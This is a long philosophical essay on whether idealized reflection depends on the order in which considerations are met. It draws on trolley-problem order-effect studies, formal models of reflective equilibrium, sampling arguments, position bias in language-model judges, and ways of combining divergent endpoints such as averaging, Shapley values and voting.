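Considering Push first changes people's judgments of Switch much more than the reverse. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found this asymmetry again with 162 participants, who judged Switch 0.6 standard deviations less acceptable after Push but did not detectably change their judgments of Push after Switch. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, with a larger sample, found a change in Push of about 0.18 standard deviations. A study of 162 people would usually miss an effect of that size, so Switch probably also affects judgments of Push, but less strongly.

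One explanation, from the psychologist Joshua Greene, is that the thought of pushing someone to their death arouses an emotional aversion that lingers when people go on to judge Switch. On this account, people who judge Switch first start by calmly counting lives, but they still feel the aversion when they reach Push.

Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann explain the asymmetry by the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, one causal path leads from the lever to the rescue of the five, and another leads from the lever to the death of the one. Push has a single path, on which the death comes between the act and the rescue. People who start with Push attend to the path from act to death, and then notice the similar path in Switch. People who start with Switch attend to the path from the lever to the rescue, which has no death on it, and Push has no similar path for them to notice.

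With further reflection, people who began with Push and people who began with Switch could converge under either explanation, but on different views of Switch. If a lingering feeling causes the shift, the feeling should fade with time, and those who began with Push should drift back toward the milder view. If Push instead draws attention to something in Switch, waiting will not make anyone forget it. But those who began with Switch could reconsider Switch after Push, notice the same thing and adopt the harsher view.

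The limited evidence tends to support the causal explanation. Wiegmann and Waldmann devised a case in which someone saves five people by pushing them off the tracks, but another person farther along then dies. Both this case and Push involve pushing, yet neither affected judgments of the other. Mihailov and his colleagues replaced Push with a case involving a remotely operated trapdoor and no physical contact. The difference between people's ratings of the two cases still depended on order, but the change in ratings for each case alone was not statistically significant.

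Another experiment, which replaced the people with teacups, fits neither explanation well. Participants had to say whether someone should break one cup to save five, and order now affected their judgments of both cases. They found diverting a toy train toward a cup less acceptable after a case in which someone throws a cup, and throwing the cup more acceptable after the train case. Mihailov and colleagues call this a puzzle. Until someone solves it, psychology offers no general way to predict which order effects longer reflection would remove.

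### Simulated reflective equilibrium

A computer can carry a much simpler kind of reflection through to its end. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), turned reflective equilibrium into a set of rules that a program can follow. The simulated agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts on some topic, and a theory, which is a set of principles that should entail those commitments. A fixed list of valid arguments determines what follows from what. The agent tries to maximize

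Z = a × account + b × systematicity + c × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles entail many sentences. Faithfulness measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones, which makes it a rough counterpart of attachment. The weights a, b and c add up to 1.

The agent first chooses the theory that gives the highest Z with its current commitments. It then holds that theory fixed and chooses the best commitments, and it repeats these two steps until nothing changes. If several options are equally good, it picks one at random.

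*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel 2023) gives an example with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The agent initially accepts that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five workmen to one, and that a bystander must not shove a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The agent then adopts the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle entails the first and third judgments but contradicts the second. The agent adopts it because a single principle that settles every case scores well on systematicity. It then gives up the judgment about diverting the trolley, which lowers faithfulness only a little, and after that no change would improve Z.

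DebateLab@KIT's web page about the model, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, explains that the process always reaches such a stopping point. But two processes can stop at different places. Freivogel measured how often this happens by generating 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and starting the agent from two random sets of commitments in each. He counted only endpoints that had the highest possible Z and in which the theory entailed all of the agent's commitments and nothing else, so that unfinished reflection couldn't explain any disagreement.

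Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such endpoint, and 10,440 of these (77%) led to exactly one. The remaining 23% led to more than one, only because the agent had broken ties differently. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one endpoint, and in 648 of these (27%) both led to the same one.

The choice of weights affects these figures, as three of the settings that Freivogel tried show:

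| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | One start leads to one endpoint | Two starts lead to the same endpoint | Endpoints from two starts are compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 23% |

Endpoints are compatible if someone could accept everything in both without contradiction. Agreement is greatest in the first row, where systematicity has the most weight, and least in the last, where faithfulness has much more weight and systematicity has little. A designer could therefore get some convergence by making the agent care more about simple, far-reaching principles. Carlsmith questions whether that would be legitimate. If science favors simplicity because the truth about nature is often simple, an idealizing subjectivist cannot justify the preference that way.

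These results bear on order dependence only indirectly, because the agent has all the arguments from the beginning. At each step, it compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. Freivogel notes that random tie-breaking is the only source of path dependence in the model. The 77% figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if early arguments changed the agent's mind before later ones arrived.

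The comparison of two starting points comes closer, since someone who has considered only A and someone who has considered only B may bring different commitments to the rest of their reflection. But Freivogel drew his starting points at random, and two runs by one person would usually begin with far more in common, so the 27% figure may be too pessimistic.

The number of sentences the agent considers also matters. With seven sentences there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, because the agent can accept each sentence, reject it or take no view. Freivogel points out that a realistic application could easily involve a hundred sentences, and so about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible sets. He expects this to produce many more ties and more endpoints. Letting the agent make small local changes would allow for larger topics, but the agent would no longer know whether it had reached the best possible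 state. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024), a report that compares four versions of the model, found that none was best in general and that full equilibria were rather rare in all four.

People who discovered that they had reached different equilibria might reconsider. Freivogel thinks they should, but the agents in his model do not interact, so they cannot make this discovery. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter modeled a community in which everyone is sure to reach an equilibrium individually. They still found it surprisingly hard to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

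### Tolerating what remains

Carlsmith's second fallback is to accept some indeterminacy. Many useful concepts are vague. Nobody can say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are bald. Likewise, idealized reflection could reject a life of eating bricks while leaving other questions open. Idealized selves might even agree about procedures, just as people who can't decide how to vote on something can all reject a voting system under which everyone loses horribly.

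The simulations give this reply some support. In a second set of tests, Freivogel started the agent from every possible nonempty set of commitments in each of 30 sets of arguments. A median of 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones, so the process eliminated most possible combinations of views. When the differences came only from ties after a single start, just 8 of 30,879 simulations had every sentence accepted at one endpoint and rejected at another.

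The endpoints agree less when the starting points vary as widely as possible. In all 30 sets of arguments, every sentence was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another. How much agreement can be relied on therefore depends on which runs count as runs by the same person. If enough runs are included, even the verdict on bricks may not be unanimous.

The comparison with baldness may also understate how serious order dependence is. Vagueness about baldness affects only borderline cases, which usually matter little. Reflecting in a different order could lead a person to a different endpoint on the question they most wanted reflection to answer, such as whether to spend their life on one cause or another. The person can combine the endpoints if they are compatible, but if they conflict, tolerance allows the person to follow any of them, which is a disappointing answer about how to live.

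Someone who wants to rely only on what the endpoints of their reflection have in common would also need to find out what those endpoints are. If they have followed only one order of considerations, however far, they have seen only one endpoint.

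## Running the reflection in many different orders

A person can discover other endpoints by going back to the beginning and reflecting again in a different order. They first list every consideration that bears on the question, then pick an order at random, with every order equally likely. They start from their initial state, go through the considerations in that order and record the endpoint. They then return to the same initial state, draw another order and repeat.

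After enough runs, the record shows how often the thinker ended at each view, perhaps 62% of the time at X, 30% at Y and 8% at Z. Turning these shares into a single verdict takes a further rule, such as following the majority. The shares themselves do not depend on any one order. A list of n considerations has n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the share of a view v is

share(v) = (number of orders o for which E(s, o) = v) / n!.

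The result of each run still depends on its order. The procedure gets around this by counting how many orders lead the person to each conclusion, and these counts are fixed for any given list of considerations.

### How many runs it takes

Nobody could try every order of a long list. Ten considerations have 3,628,800 orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. But a random sample can estimate the shares, just as a poll of voters can. Suppose that a share p of all orders lead to a view, and that a share p̂ of N random runs do. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

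P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²).

For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 5 percentage points, ε and the right-hand side are both 0.05. Solving for N gives ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. The formula doesn't include the number of considerations, so a list of a thousand would also need only 738 runs, though each run would take longer. A margin of 1 point requires 18,445 runs. Estimating the shares of twenty different views to within 5 points, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, requires 1,337 runs.

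A sample of this size can still miss rare endpoints. If one order in a thousand leads to a certain view, there is a 48% chance that none of the 738 runs will end there. This matters to someone who wants to rely on what all the endpoints share. If no run ends with them devoting their life to eating bricks, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of the orders would lead there, but they can't conclude that none would.

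A person learns very little from two or three runs. If 90% of orders lead to X, two random runs will agree 82% of the time, and the person may wrongly conclude that order makes no difference. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) examined a similar shortcut with two small language models that ranked lists of films or videos. For each list, Du measured how much a model's ranking changed between two input orders and how much it varied across four new ones. The correlation was between −0.06 and 0.28. It rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when the second measure included the two original orders, because the small sample was then being checked partly against itself.

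For a thinker that runs on a computer, 738 runs take a modest amount of compute, and they can all take place at the same time. Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium involved far more runs.

Having living people reflect in many different orders is prohibitively expensive. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that took people through two issues in two orders. It was part of a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups and questions experts. Of 1,032 people interviewed in and around New Haven, Connecticut, 133 came for a weekend, and the organizers paid them $200 each. Half the groups discussed the local airport on Saturday morning and the sharing of tax revenue between towns in the afternoon. The other half did the reverse, and everyone returned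 to both issues on Sunday.

Farrar and colleagues measured support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control on an index from −1 to 1. People who discussed revenue sharing first moved 0.31 toward sharing after that session and another 0.09 by the end. Those who discussed the airport first barely moved after that session, then moved 0.32 toward sharing. The total shifts, about 0.40 and 0.31, were much closer than the shifts halfway through, so the large gap at that point was mostly an updating effect. The experiment was designed to isolate the effect of the formal discussions, so it is a poor test of whether order caused the remaining difference.

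This comparison of two issues in two orders took a weekend and cost about $26,600 in payments to participants. Nobody took part twice, so the results can show how the groups' averages differed, but not where any participant would have ended up in the other group. One person who did a run every weekend would need about fourteen years to complete 738 runs, and would begin the second already knowing how the first had ended.

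### How many considerations there are

Giving every order the same chance requires a list of considerations, and the same arguments can be listed in more than one way. In the earlier example, A supports X with strength 3, B supports Y with strength 4, and the person's current view gets a bonus of 2. One of the two orders ends at X, so X gets half the runs. Now suppose B has two parts and someone lists them separately as B₁ and B₂, each with strength 2.

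| Orders | What happens | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A, B₁, B₂ or A, B₂, B₁ | X has 3 + 2 = 5, and Y reaches only 4 | X |
| B₁, A, B₂ or B₂, A, B₁ | Y has 2 + 2 = 4 when A gives X 3, and Y then rises to 6 | Y |
| B₁, B₂, A or B₂, B₁, A | Y has 4 + 2 = 6, and X reaches only 3 | Y |

X now gets one third of the runs, although the person, the arguments and the total support for each view are the same as before. If B were split into three equal parts, X would get a quarter. More runs would only measure these shares more precisely.

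Dividing an argument can also hurt the view it supports. If someone instead splits A into two parts of strength 1.5 and leaves B whole, X again falls to one third of the runs. B can now arrive after only half of A, when its 4 points beat the 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 points for X. A designer therefore cannot correct for the effect just by giving each side the same number of entries.

Even a pure repetition can change the shares. Suppose the list includes B twice, and the thinker recognizes the second copy and gives it no weight. X still gets only a third of the runs, because two of the three entries that could come first favor Y. Removing duplicates, such as the twenty friends' argument for vegetarianism, would solve this problem, but it wouldn't help with B₁ and B₂, since each adds something to the other. The principle of indifference in probability has a similar problem. It assigns equal probabilities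 to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them, so the probabilities depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities.

One reply is to give equal chances to topics instead of entries, by randomly ordering the topics and then the considerations within each. If B₁ and B₂ belong to one topic and A to another, X gets half the runs again, however finely anyone divides B. But topics are no easier to count than arguments. An argument about factory farming could belong with animals, food or the limits of markets, and if B₁ and B₂ fall under different topics, X's share of the runs falls back to one third. Finishing each topic before starting the next also rules out every order in which A comes between the two parts of B.

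Another possibility is to weight each order by how likely the person would be to meet the considerations in that order during an ordinary life or education. This solves the counting problem, because the chance that someone hears A before any part of B is the same whether a list shows B as one entry or two. But that chance depends on where the person lives and whom they know. Carlsmith's character who moved to Delaware with Suzy would be likely to meet Seneca early, and an argument with wealthy backers would come first more often and gain more from attachment. It makes sense to favor the likely orders when predicting what the person will come to value. It is much less clear why those orders should determine what the person ought to value, since the worry about order dependence began with accidents of this kind.

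It makes more sense to exclude orders in which an argument comes before something it presupposes, because nobody can weigh an objection before hearing the claim it attacks. Such restrictions can greatly reduce the number of orders. If ten considerations form two chains of five, and each chain has to stay in sequence, only 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252 orders remain. Sampling works as before, except that the random draw is only from the permitted orders.

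Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, propose a similar limit for language models, saying that averaging over orders is justified only if reordering leaves the task unchanged. They compared two prediction tasks, one in which the order of the examples carried no information and one in which the first example had a special meaning. They then removed the model's information about each example's position. In the first task, this cut the variation between orders to about a twentieth and barely raised the prediction error, from 0.62 to 0.64 on a logarithmic scale. In the second, the error rose from 0.12 to 0.66, because the model could no longer identify which example came first.

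Excluding orders does not settle how to count considerations, though. If B₁ has to come before B₂, three orders remain and one of them ends at X, so the share is still a third. A restriction can also decide the result. If understanding B requires A, the only permitted order is A and then B, and every run ends at X. Objections will often produce this pattern, since they have to come after the claims they target, and by then the thinker may already be attached to those claims. The restriction has a stated reason, so it does not create a privileged order as defined here. But a reason about what the thinker can understand does not show that the earlier view deserves the extra weight.

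### When carry-over does not cancel

Experimental psychologists have varied the order of conditions for decades. In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through every condition, so practice or fatigue from one condition can affect performance in the next. Experimenters counterbalance by giving different participants the conditions in different orders.

They have also found ways to manage with few orders. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, described how to construct sets of orders in which every treatment comes directly after every other treatment equally often. An even number of treatments needs only as many orders as there are treatments, and an odd number needs twice as many. With four considerations, these four orders are enough:

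- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each letter appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. Ten considerations would need only ten orders, which an experimenter could assign to ten groups of volunteers. But this design balances only the influence of the item immediately before, and someone who forms a view at the first consideration can stay attached to it for the rest of the run.

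Counterbalancing also relies on carry-over being symmetric, meaning that each condition affects the other to the same extent, as *The Problem of Carryover Effects*, a statistics teaching page, explains. A companion page, *Carryover Effects*, gives an example in which participants score 8 in the first condition and 5 in the second when that condition comes first. Whichever condition comes later gains 2 points, which makes the scores 10 and 7. Averaging over both orders gives 9 and 6, so the difference is still 3.

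Now change one number, so that the second condition gains 6 points from coming later instead of 2. Its average rises to 8, and the difference between the conditions shrinks to 1. In general, if d is the difference between the conditions when each comes first, and c₁ and c₂ are what they gain from coming second, averaging over both orders gives

d + (c₁ − c₂) / 2.

The carry-over disappears from the comparison only if c₁ and c₂ are equal. The psychologist E. C. Poulton called the unequal case asymmetric transfer. Greenwald (1976) reports that Poulton warned generally against within-subjects designs because exposure to other treatments gives participants a context for each one. Greenwald thought experimenters should moderate such cautions without abandoning them.

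Order effects on moral judgments can be asymmetric. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, the mean rating of Switch was 1 point higher when it came second, while the mean rating of Push was only 0.3 lower. (The ratings of Switch include those of people who judged Drop instead of Push.) The gap between the cases is 2.3 points when each comes first and 1.65 when the ratings are averaged over both orders. Whether 1.65 is an improvement depends on why the ratings changed. If the cause is the lingering aversion Greene describes, and it has no bearing on Switch, averaging keeps half of the distortion. But if Wiegmann and Waldmann are right, and what people notice in Switch is important, averaging removes half of its effect on the ratings.

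Asymmetry can also affect complete runs. Suppose Carlsmith's novel that turns altruists into egoists supports egoism with a strength of 5.5, nine arguments support altruism with a strength of 1 each, and attachment plays no part. If the strengths simply add up, altruism wins by 9 to 5.5 in every order. But suppose that after reading the novel, the person gives no weight to any further argument for altruism. Altruism then wins only if at least six of the arguments come before the novel, so the novel has to be seventh or later. That happens in 40% of random orders, and the other 60% end in egoism. None of the arguments for altruism has a comparable effect on how the person reads the novel, so nothing in the other runs offsets its influence.

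Experimenters who suspect asymmetric transfer can analyze just the scores from each participant's first condition. A reflecting person cannot do this, because an endpoint by definition comes after all the considerations. They would have to measure the novel's influence and subtract it. That assumes the influence is a bias, which the altruist and the egoist disagree about. Farrar and colleagues mention the possibility that, in their own experiment, discussing revenue sharing prepares people better for discussing the airport than the reverse, an effect few people would want to subtract.

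### Averaging over orders in language models

Researchers now regularly run language models on the same material in different orders. The models suit this procedure well because each run can start from the same state, with no memory of the others. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) called their version permutation self-consistency in *Found in the Middle*. They gave a model the same list to sort twenty times, shuffling the list each time but keeping the instructions fixed. They then merged the twenty answers into the ranking that had the fewest total disagreements with them, where a disagreement is a pair of items that two rankings put in opposite orders.

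The merged rankings were better than ordinary single answers on all three sorting tasks and for all seven models. When GPT-4 sorted arithmetic expressions by value, its correlation with the correct order rose from 0.835 to 0.896. The much smaller Mistral-7B improved from 0.347 to 0.529. Results were mixed for RankVicuna, a model that ranks passages by relevance, probably because its training had already made it less sensitive to order. Tang and colleagues also proved that the merged ranking approaches the correct one as the number of shuffles grows, if each answer gets some pairs right and its errors are random. Such errors have no common direction, so they cancel out, much as symmetric carry-over does.

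A few orders usually give most of the benefit. Tang and colleagues obtained 67% of the improvement from twenty rankings with only five. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models grade texts using a list of descriptions, one for each score, and varied the order of the list. Among the models that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%. Reading the list ten times in the same order gave only 8%. These numbers of orders are far below 738 because the researchers wanted better answers on average across many items, not a precise estimate of how often each order would change one particular answer.

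The exact choice of orders also mattered little. In ten of twelve tests, Xu and colleagues found no detectable difference between random orders and a set in which each score appeared equally often in every position. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) reports that weighting sixteen orders of the same evidence equally performed almost exactly as well as using optimized weights. This is encouraging for a procedure that treats all orders alike, but every order contained the same pieces of evidence, so the result does not show how to divide the evidence into pieces.

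Many recent measurements of order effects come from language models that judge which of two answers is better. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of 1,120 pairs and found that the verdict failed to reverse as it should for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% with Llama3-8B-Instruct. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), which compared videos edited by people and by AI, the human version won 55.6% of the time when the judge saw it first and 20.2% when it came second. The benchmark reports the average, 37.9%. Repeated judgments in the same order were highly consistent, so repeating them without swapping the order would have made a heavily biased result look reliable.

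The size of the bias varies greatly between models, including recent ones. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a negligible position effect of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and an effect of about −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which strongly favored the answer it saw second. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models as judges of advertising in chatbot answers. Only GPT-5.4 showed no detectable order preference in either of the two conditions.

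Averaging both orders removes a judge's preference for a position, but the bias still makes the verdicts less sensitive to quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defines D as how much more often a judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. After averaging, equally good answers come out equal. But when the answers differ slightly in quality, the averaged verdicts respond to the difference only about 1 − D² times as strongly as the judge would without the bias, or 0.36 times in this example. This is because the judge mostly picks whichever answer comes first, so over the two orders each answer wins about half the time, almost regardless of quality. If an unbiased judge would prefer the better answer 73% of the time, this one prefers it about 60% of the time after averaging.

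Measurements on real judges closely followed this formula. For Llama-4-Scout, averaging left the response to quality at 54% of the value Liu and colleagues got by estimating the position effect and allowing for it. On one benchmark, ignoring position put claude-v1 first, while allowing for position put GPT-4 first, as human voters did.

The example with A and B has the same weakness. With a bonus of 2, X gets half the runs whether B has a strength of 1.5 or 4.5, because whichever consideration comes first wins. An even split among the endpoints could mean that the arguments are about equally strong, or that attachment outweighs the difference in their strength. A person could try to estimate the attachment and correct for it, as Liu and colleagues do for position, but they would have no human votes to check the correction against.

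Shuffling one set of items can also leave another set in a fixed order. When Xu and colleagues had models grade a text on several criteria at once, the score for a criterion depended on its position in the list in 58 of 60 tests, by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Shuffling the possible scores would not have removed this effect. Likewise, someone could shuffle ten moral arguments but forget to shuffle the examples within each one.

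Better agreement between orders does not guarantee better answers, either. Du merged the rankings from four orders and checked whether popular and less popular items got the prominence their relevance warranted. For both models, merging brought the rankings closer to that target for films but moved them further away for videos. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 multiple-choice questions and averaged its answers over sixteen orders of the worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 69.9% for a typical single order and 70.1% after averaging, which is not a detectable improvement. The averaged answers were wrong on 359 questions, and the model had got 319 of those wrong in all sixteen orders. Similarly, a prejudice that a person has before reflecting could affect every run, and all 738 runs might agree because of it.

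## Combining the verdicts that different orders produce

Agreement between runs can mislead a person, but disagreement is a more immediate problem because they can act on only one answer. Suppose a donor has enough money to found one institution and has reflected on the choice many times, taking the considerations in a random order each time. Her runs ended at three sets of values, X, Y and Z. The table shows how strongly she would value each institution under each set, from 0 to 10.

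| Endpoint | Share of runs | Sanctuary | Hospital | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 35% | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Z | 25% | 6 | 0 | 10 |

She could average these values, count each run as a vote, draw one endpoint at random, or do only what all the endpoints support.

### Averaging the values

If she weights each endpoint by its share of the runs, the sanctuary scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.5. The hospital scores 5.9 and the museum 4.6, so she founds the hospital. The order in which she adds the endpoints doesn't affect the result.

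Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recommends a similar calculation to people whose values change over time. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike now but might not mind then. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a later blog post, he describes himself for this purpose as a collective of selves with different values. He proposes that such a person combine their present beliefs about the facts with a weighted average of their past, present and future selves' utilities, which are numbers for how strongly each self values an outcome. The arithmetic is the same as for X, Y and Z, although those are alternative results of the same reflection and Pettigrew's selves belong to different times in one life.

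Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should stay as close as possible to the views it combines. Suppose three friends value a trip to the cinema and a game of darts at (3, 6), (8, 9) and (6, 3), and someone proposes (6, 1) as their joint view. The pair (6, 4) is closer to all three friends, so (6, 1) is needlessly far from everyone. Pettigrew proves that every proposal except a weighted average has this defect, if we measure distance as we would between points on a map. The weighted averages fill the triangle whose corners are the friends' own views.

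The argument does not pick out a point inside the triangle, so it gives the donor no reason to use shares of runs as her weights. Those shares also change when someone lists one argument as two. Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on weights, but suggests giving more weight to selves who share more memories, beliefs and values with the present one.

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that the weights then determine the verdict. In one of the book's cases, Fernando can commit part of his pension to charity, though he knows he will prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets after he retires. Giving more weight to his present self favors charity. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. For her, the same weighting favors the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give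 more weight to the morally better values, but an idealizing subjectivist can't say which values those are before the endpoints have been combined. Weighting by connectedness would also work badly for the donor, because the runs that changed her mind most would count least.

An average can also depend on whether she takes it before or after learning something new, because, as Pettigrew notes, averaging probabilities does not commute with conditioning. Suppose two equally common endpoints give her probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that fish feel pain, and she then learns a fact that multiplies the odds by 4. If she has already averaged, she moves from 0.5 to 0.8. If she first applies the fact at each endpoint, the probabilities rise to about 0.94 and 0.5, which average to 0.72. So when a new consideration turns up late, she has to go back and add it to every run before she averages.

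### Putting the endpoints on one scale

The donor's average makes sense only if a 10 at X represents as strong a preference as a 10 at Y. A person's choices, even between gambles, don't settle this because they don't fix the zero or the unit of their utilities, much as the facts about heat don't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the donor halves every number in row Y, the self who ends at Y would still make the same choices, but the sanctuary now wins with 5.5 against 4.15 for the hospital. If she instead doubles the numbers in row Z, the museum wins with 7.1 against 7 for the sanctuary.

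The donor needs a common unit but not a common zero, because adding 100 to every number in a row raises all three averages equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Pettigrew has to fix both because, in his cases, the choice affects which selves will exist. Only someone who adopts a child, for example, will come to have a parent's values. The donor's choice has no such effect, since her runs end at X, Y and Z whatever she founds.

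She could stipulate that the worst outcome at every endpoint counts as 0 and the best as 10. Pettigrew calls this the zero-one rule (his scale runs from 0 to 1) and rejects it with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more and more horrible outcomes. Each new horror becomes the 0 on his scale, so his utility for a lemon ice cream rises. The donor's table already follows the rule. Now suppose she thinks of a fourth option, an arms factory, which she would rate at 0 under X and Z but at −30 under Y. When she rescales row Y to run from 0 to 10, the sanctuary's score there rises from 0 to 7.5. Its average rises to about 8.1, and it overtakes the hospital, although she would not choose the factory at any endpoint.

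The economist John Harsanyi proposed that one person imagine being each of the others under each possible outcome, and rank all the combinations. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for selves very unlike their present one. Someone without children may be unable to judge whether losing their job now would be worse than being a parent whose child loses a job. The donor also can't fully understand the endpoints before she reflects, and afterwards she would compare them from the standpoint of the one she reached.

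Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, suggested looking for two outcomes to which all the theories assign the same values. Pettigrew thinks this fails for a person's present and future selves. His character Aneri, who may join the police, expects to keep preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla. But a complete outcome also includes her career, which she will value differently once she is a police officer.

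His own solution compares changes in value. Suppose Aneri now assigns 4 to being a police officer who eats vanilla and 6 to being one who eats chocolate. Later she judges that the chocolate outcome has gained value equal to the original difference between the two, which was 2. The chocolate outcome is then worth 8 to her, and a second comparison of this kind fixes the rest of her new scale.

The self who ends at X never held the values of Y, so she can't compare the two directly. But every run began from the same state, so each later self could compare her values with those the donor had before reflecting, and these comparisons would connect X to Y. This seems the most promising method for the donor, though it relies on a greatly changed person to remember accurately how much things used to matter to her.

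Even a correct scale can produce an unwelcome result. If the self who ends at Z really cares twice as much as the others, the museum wins even though three-quarters of the runs end elsewhere. An endpoint reached in only one run in a hundred could decide the outcome if its stakes were large enough.

### The Shapley value as a precedent

Economists have long divided the proceeds of cooperation by averaging over orders. Suppose Ann has a left glove, Bob and Carol each have a right glove, and a pair sells for $6. They join a group one at a time, and each receives whatever they add to its worth. Ann adds nothing if she comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, and $6 in the other four, so her average is $4. Bob adds $6 only when the order is Ann, Bob, Carol, so his average is $1, and so is Carol's.

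These averages are the players' Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. The reasoning in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) is that payments of this kind depend heavily on the order, so where the players have no natural order it is reasonable to average over all of them. Shapley also proved that no other division meets four conditions, which *A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality* (2018) lists and *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) explains:

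- Efficiency: the payments add up to the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: equivalent players receive equal amounts.
- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Linearity: the payments are linear in the worths, so if two games are added together, each player's payments are too.

The first condition assumes that the whole group has a fixed worth. The gloves sell for $6 whoever joins first, and the order affects only how the players divide the money. When reflection is order dependent, the order changes the final result. In the earlier example, A and B lead to X in one order and to Y in the other, so there is no fixed joint result to divide between them.

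Game theorists study games in which a group's worth depends on the order of its members. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) treats the ordinary game as the special case in which every order of the same members has the same worth. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) presents two extensions of the Shapley value to the general case, so there is more than one way to average when order affects a group's worth. Whether players are treated equally also depends on which orders are possible. When some players must come before others, as in *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019), a player's share increases with their "hierarchical strength".

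The precedent therefore supports treating orders alike when nobody has a reason to favor one, but it does not show that a person should value the average of conflicting endpoints.

### Voting and the agenda

Voting does not require a common scale because it uses only a ranking from each endpoint. If the donor counts first choices, the sanctuary wins with 40% of the runs. But 60% of the runs rank the museum above the sanctuary, so she might prefer to compare the institutions in pairs.

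| Comparison | Winner | Endpoints that prefer the winner | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary and hospital | Sanctuary | X and Z | 65% |
| Hospital and museum | Hospital | X and Y | 75% |
| Museum and sanctuary | Museum | Y and Z | 60% |

A majority of endpoints prefer the sanctuary to the hospital, the hospital to the museum, and the museum to the sanctuary. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though each endpoint has a consistent ranking.

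The donor could try to settle the matter by comparing two institutions first and then comparing the winner with the third. If she starts with the sanctuary and the hospital, the sanctuary wins and then loses to the museum. If she starts with the hospital and the museum, the sanctuary is the final winner, and if she starts with the museum and the sanctuary, the hospital is. The institution left for the last vote always wins, so the result depends on the order of votes, even though she ran her reflection in many orders to keep the order of arguments from deciding it. Choosing the order of votes at random would give each institution one chance in three, regardless of what share of the runs produced each verdict.

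Other voting rules have no agenda, but they run into a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings into one consistent ranking can meet all of these conditions, as Pettigrew sets them out:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single voter's ranking always prevails.
- The combined ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

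Pettigrew thinks the third condition is the one to doubt. The Borda count, which violates it, gives each option more points the higher a voter places it. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, the donor's averages are 2.10 for the hospital, 2.05 for the sanctuary and 1.85 for the museum, so the hospital wins. But without the museum, which came last, the sanctuary beats the hospital by 65% to 35%.

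Pettigrew defends this kind of dependence on the grounds that when someone places several options between two others, that is rough evidence that they much prefer the higher one. He adds that voters can manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences, whereas a calculation about a person's selves uses their true rankings. The evidence from rankings is only rough because one self might value a police career enormously and four other careers hardly at all, while another ranks all five in the same order but values them almost equally. He concludes that anyone who knows the strengths of the preferences should average those instead, which brings back the problem of a common scale.

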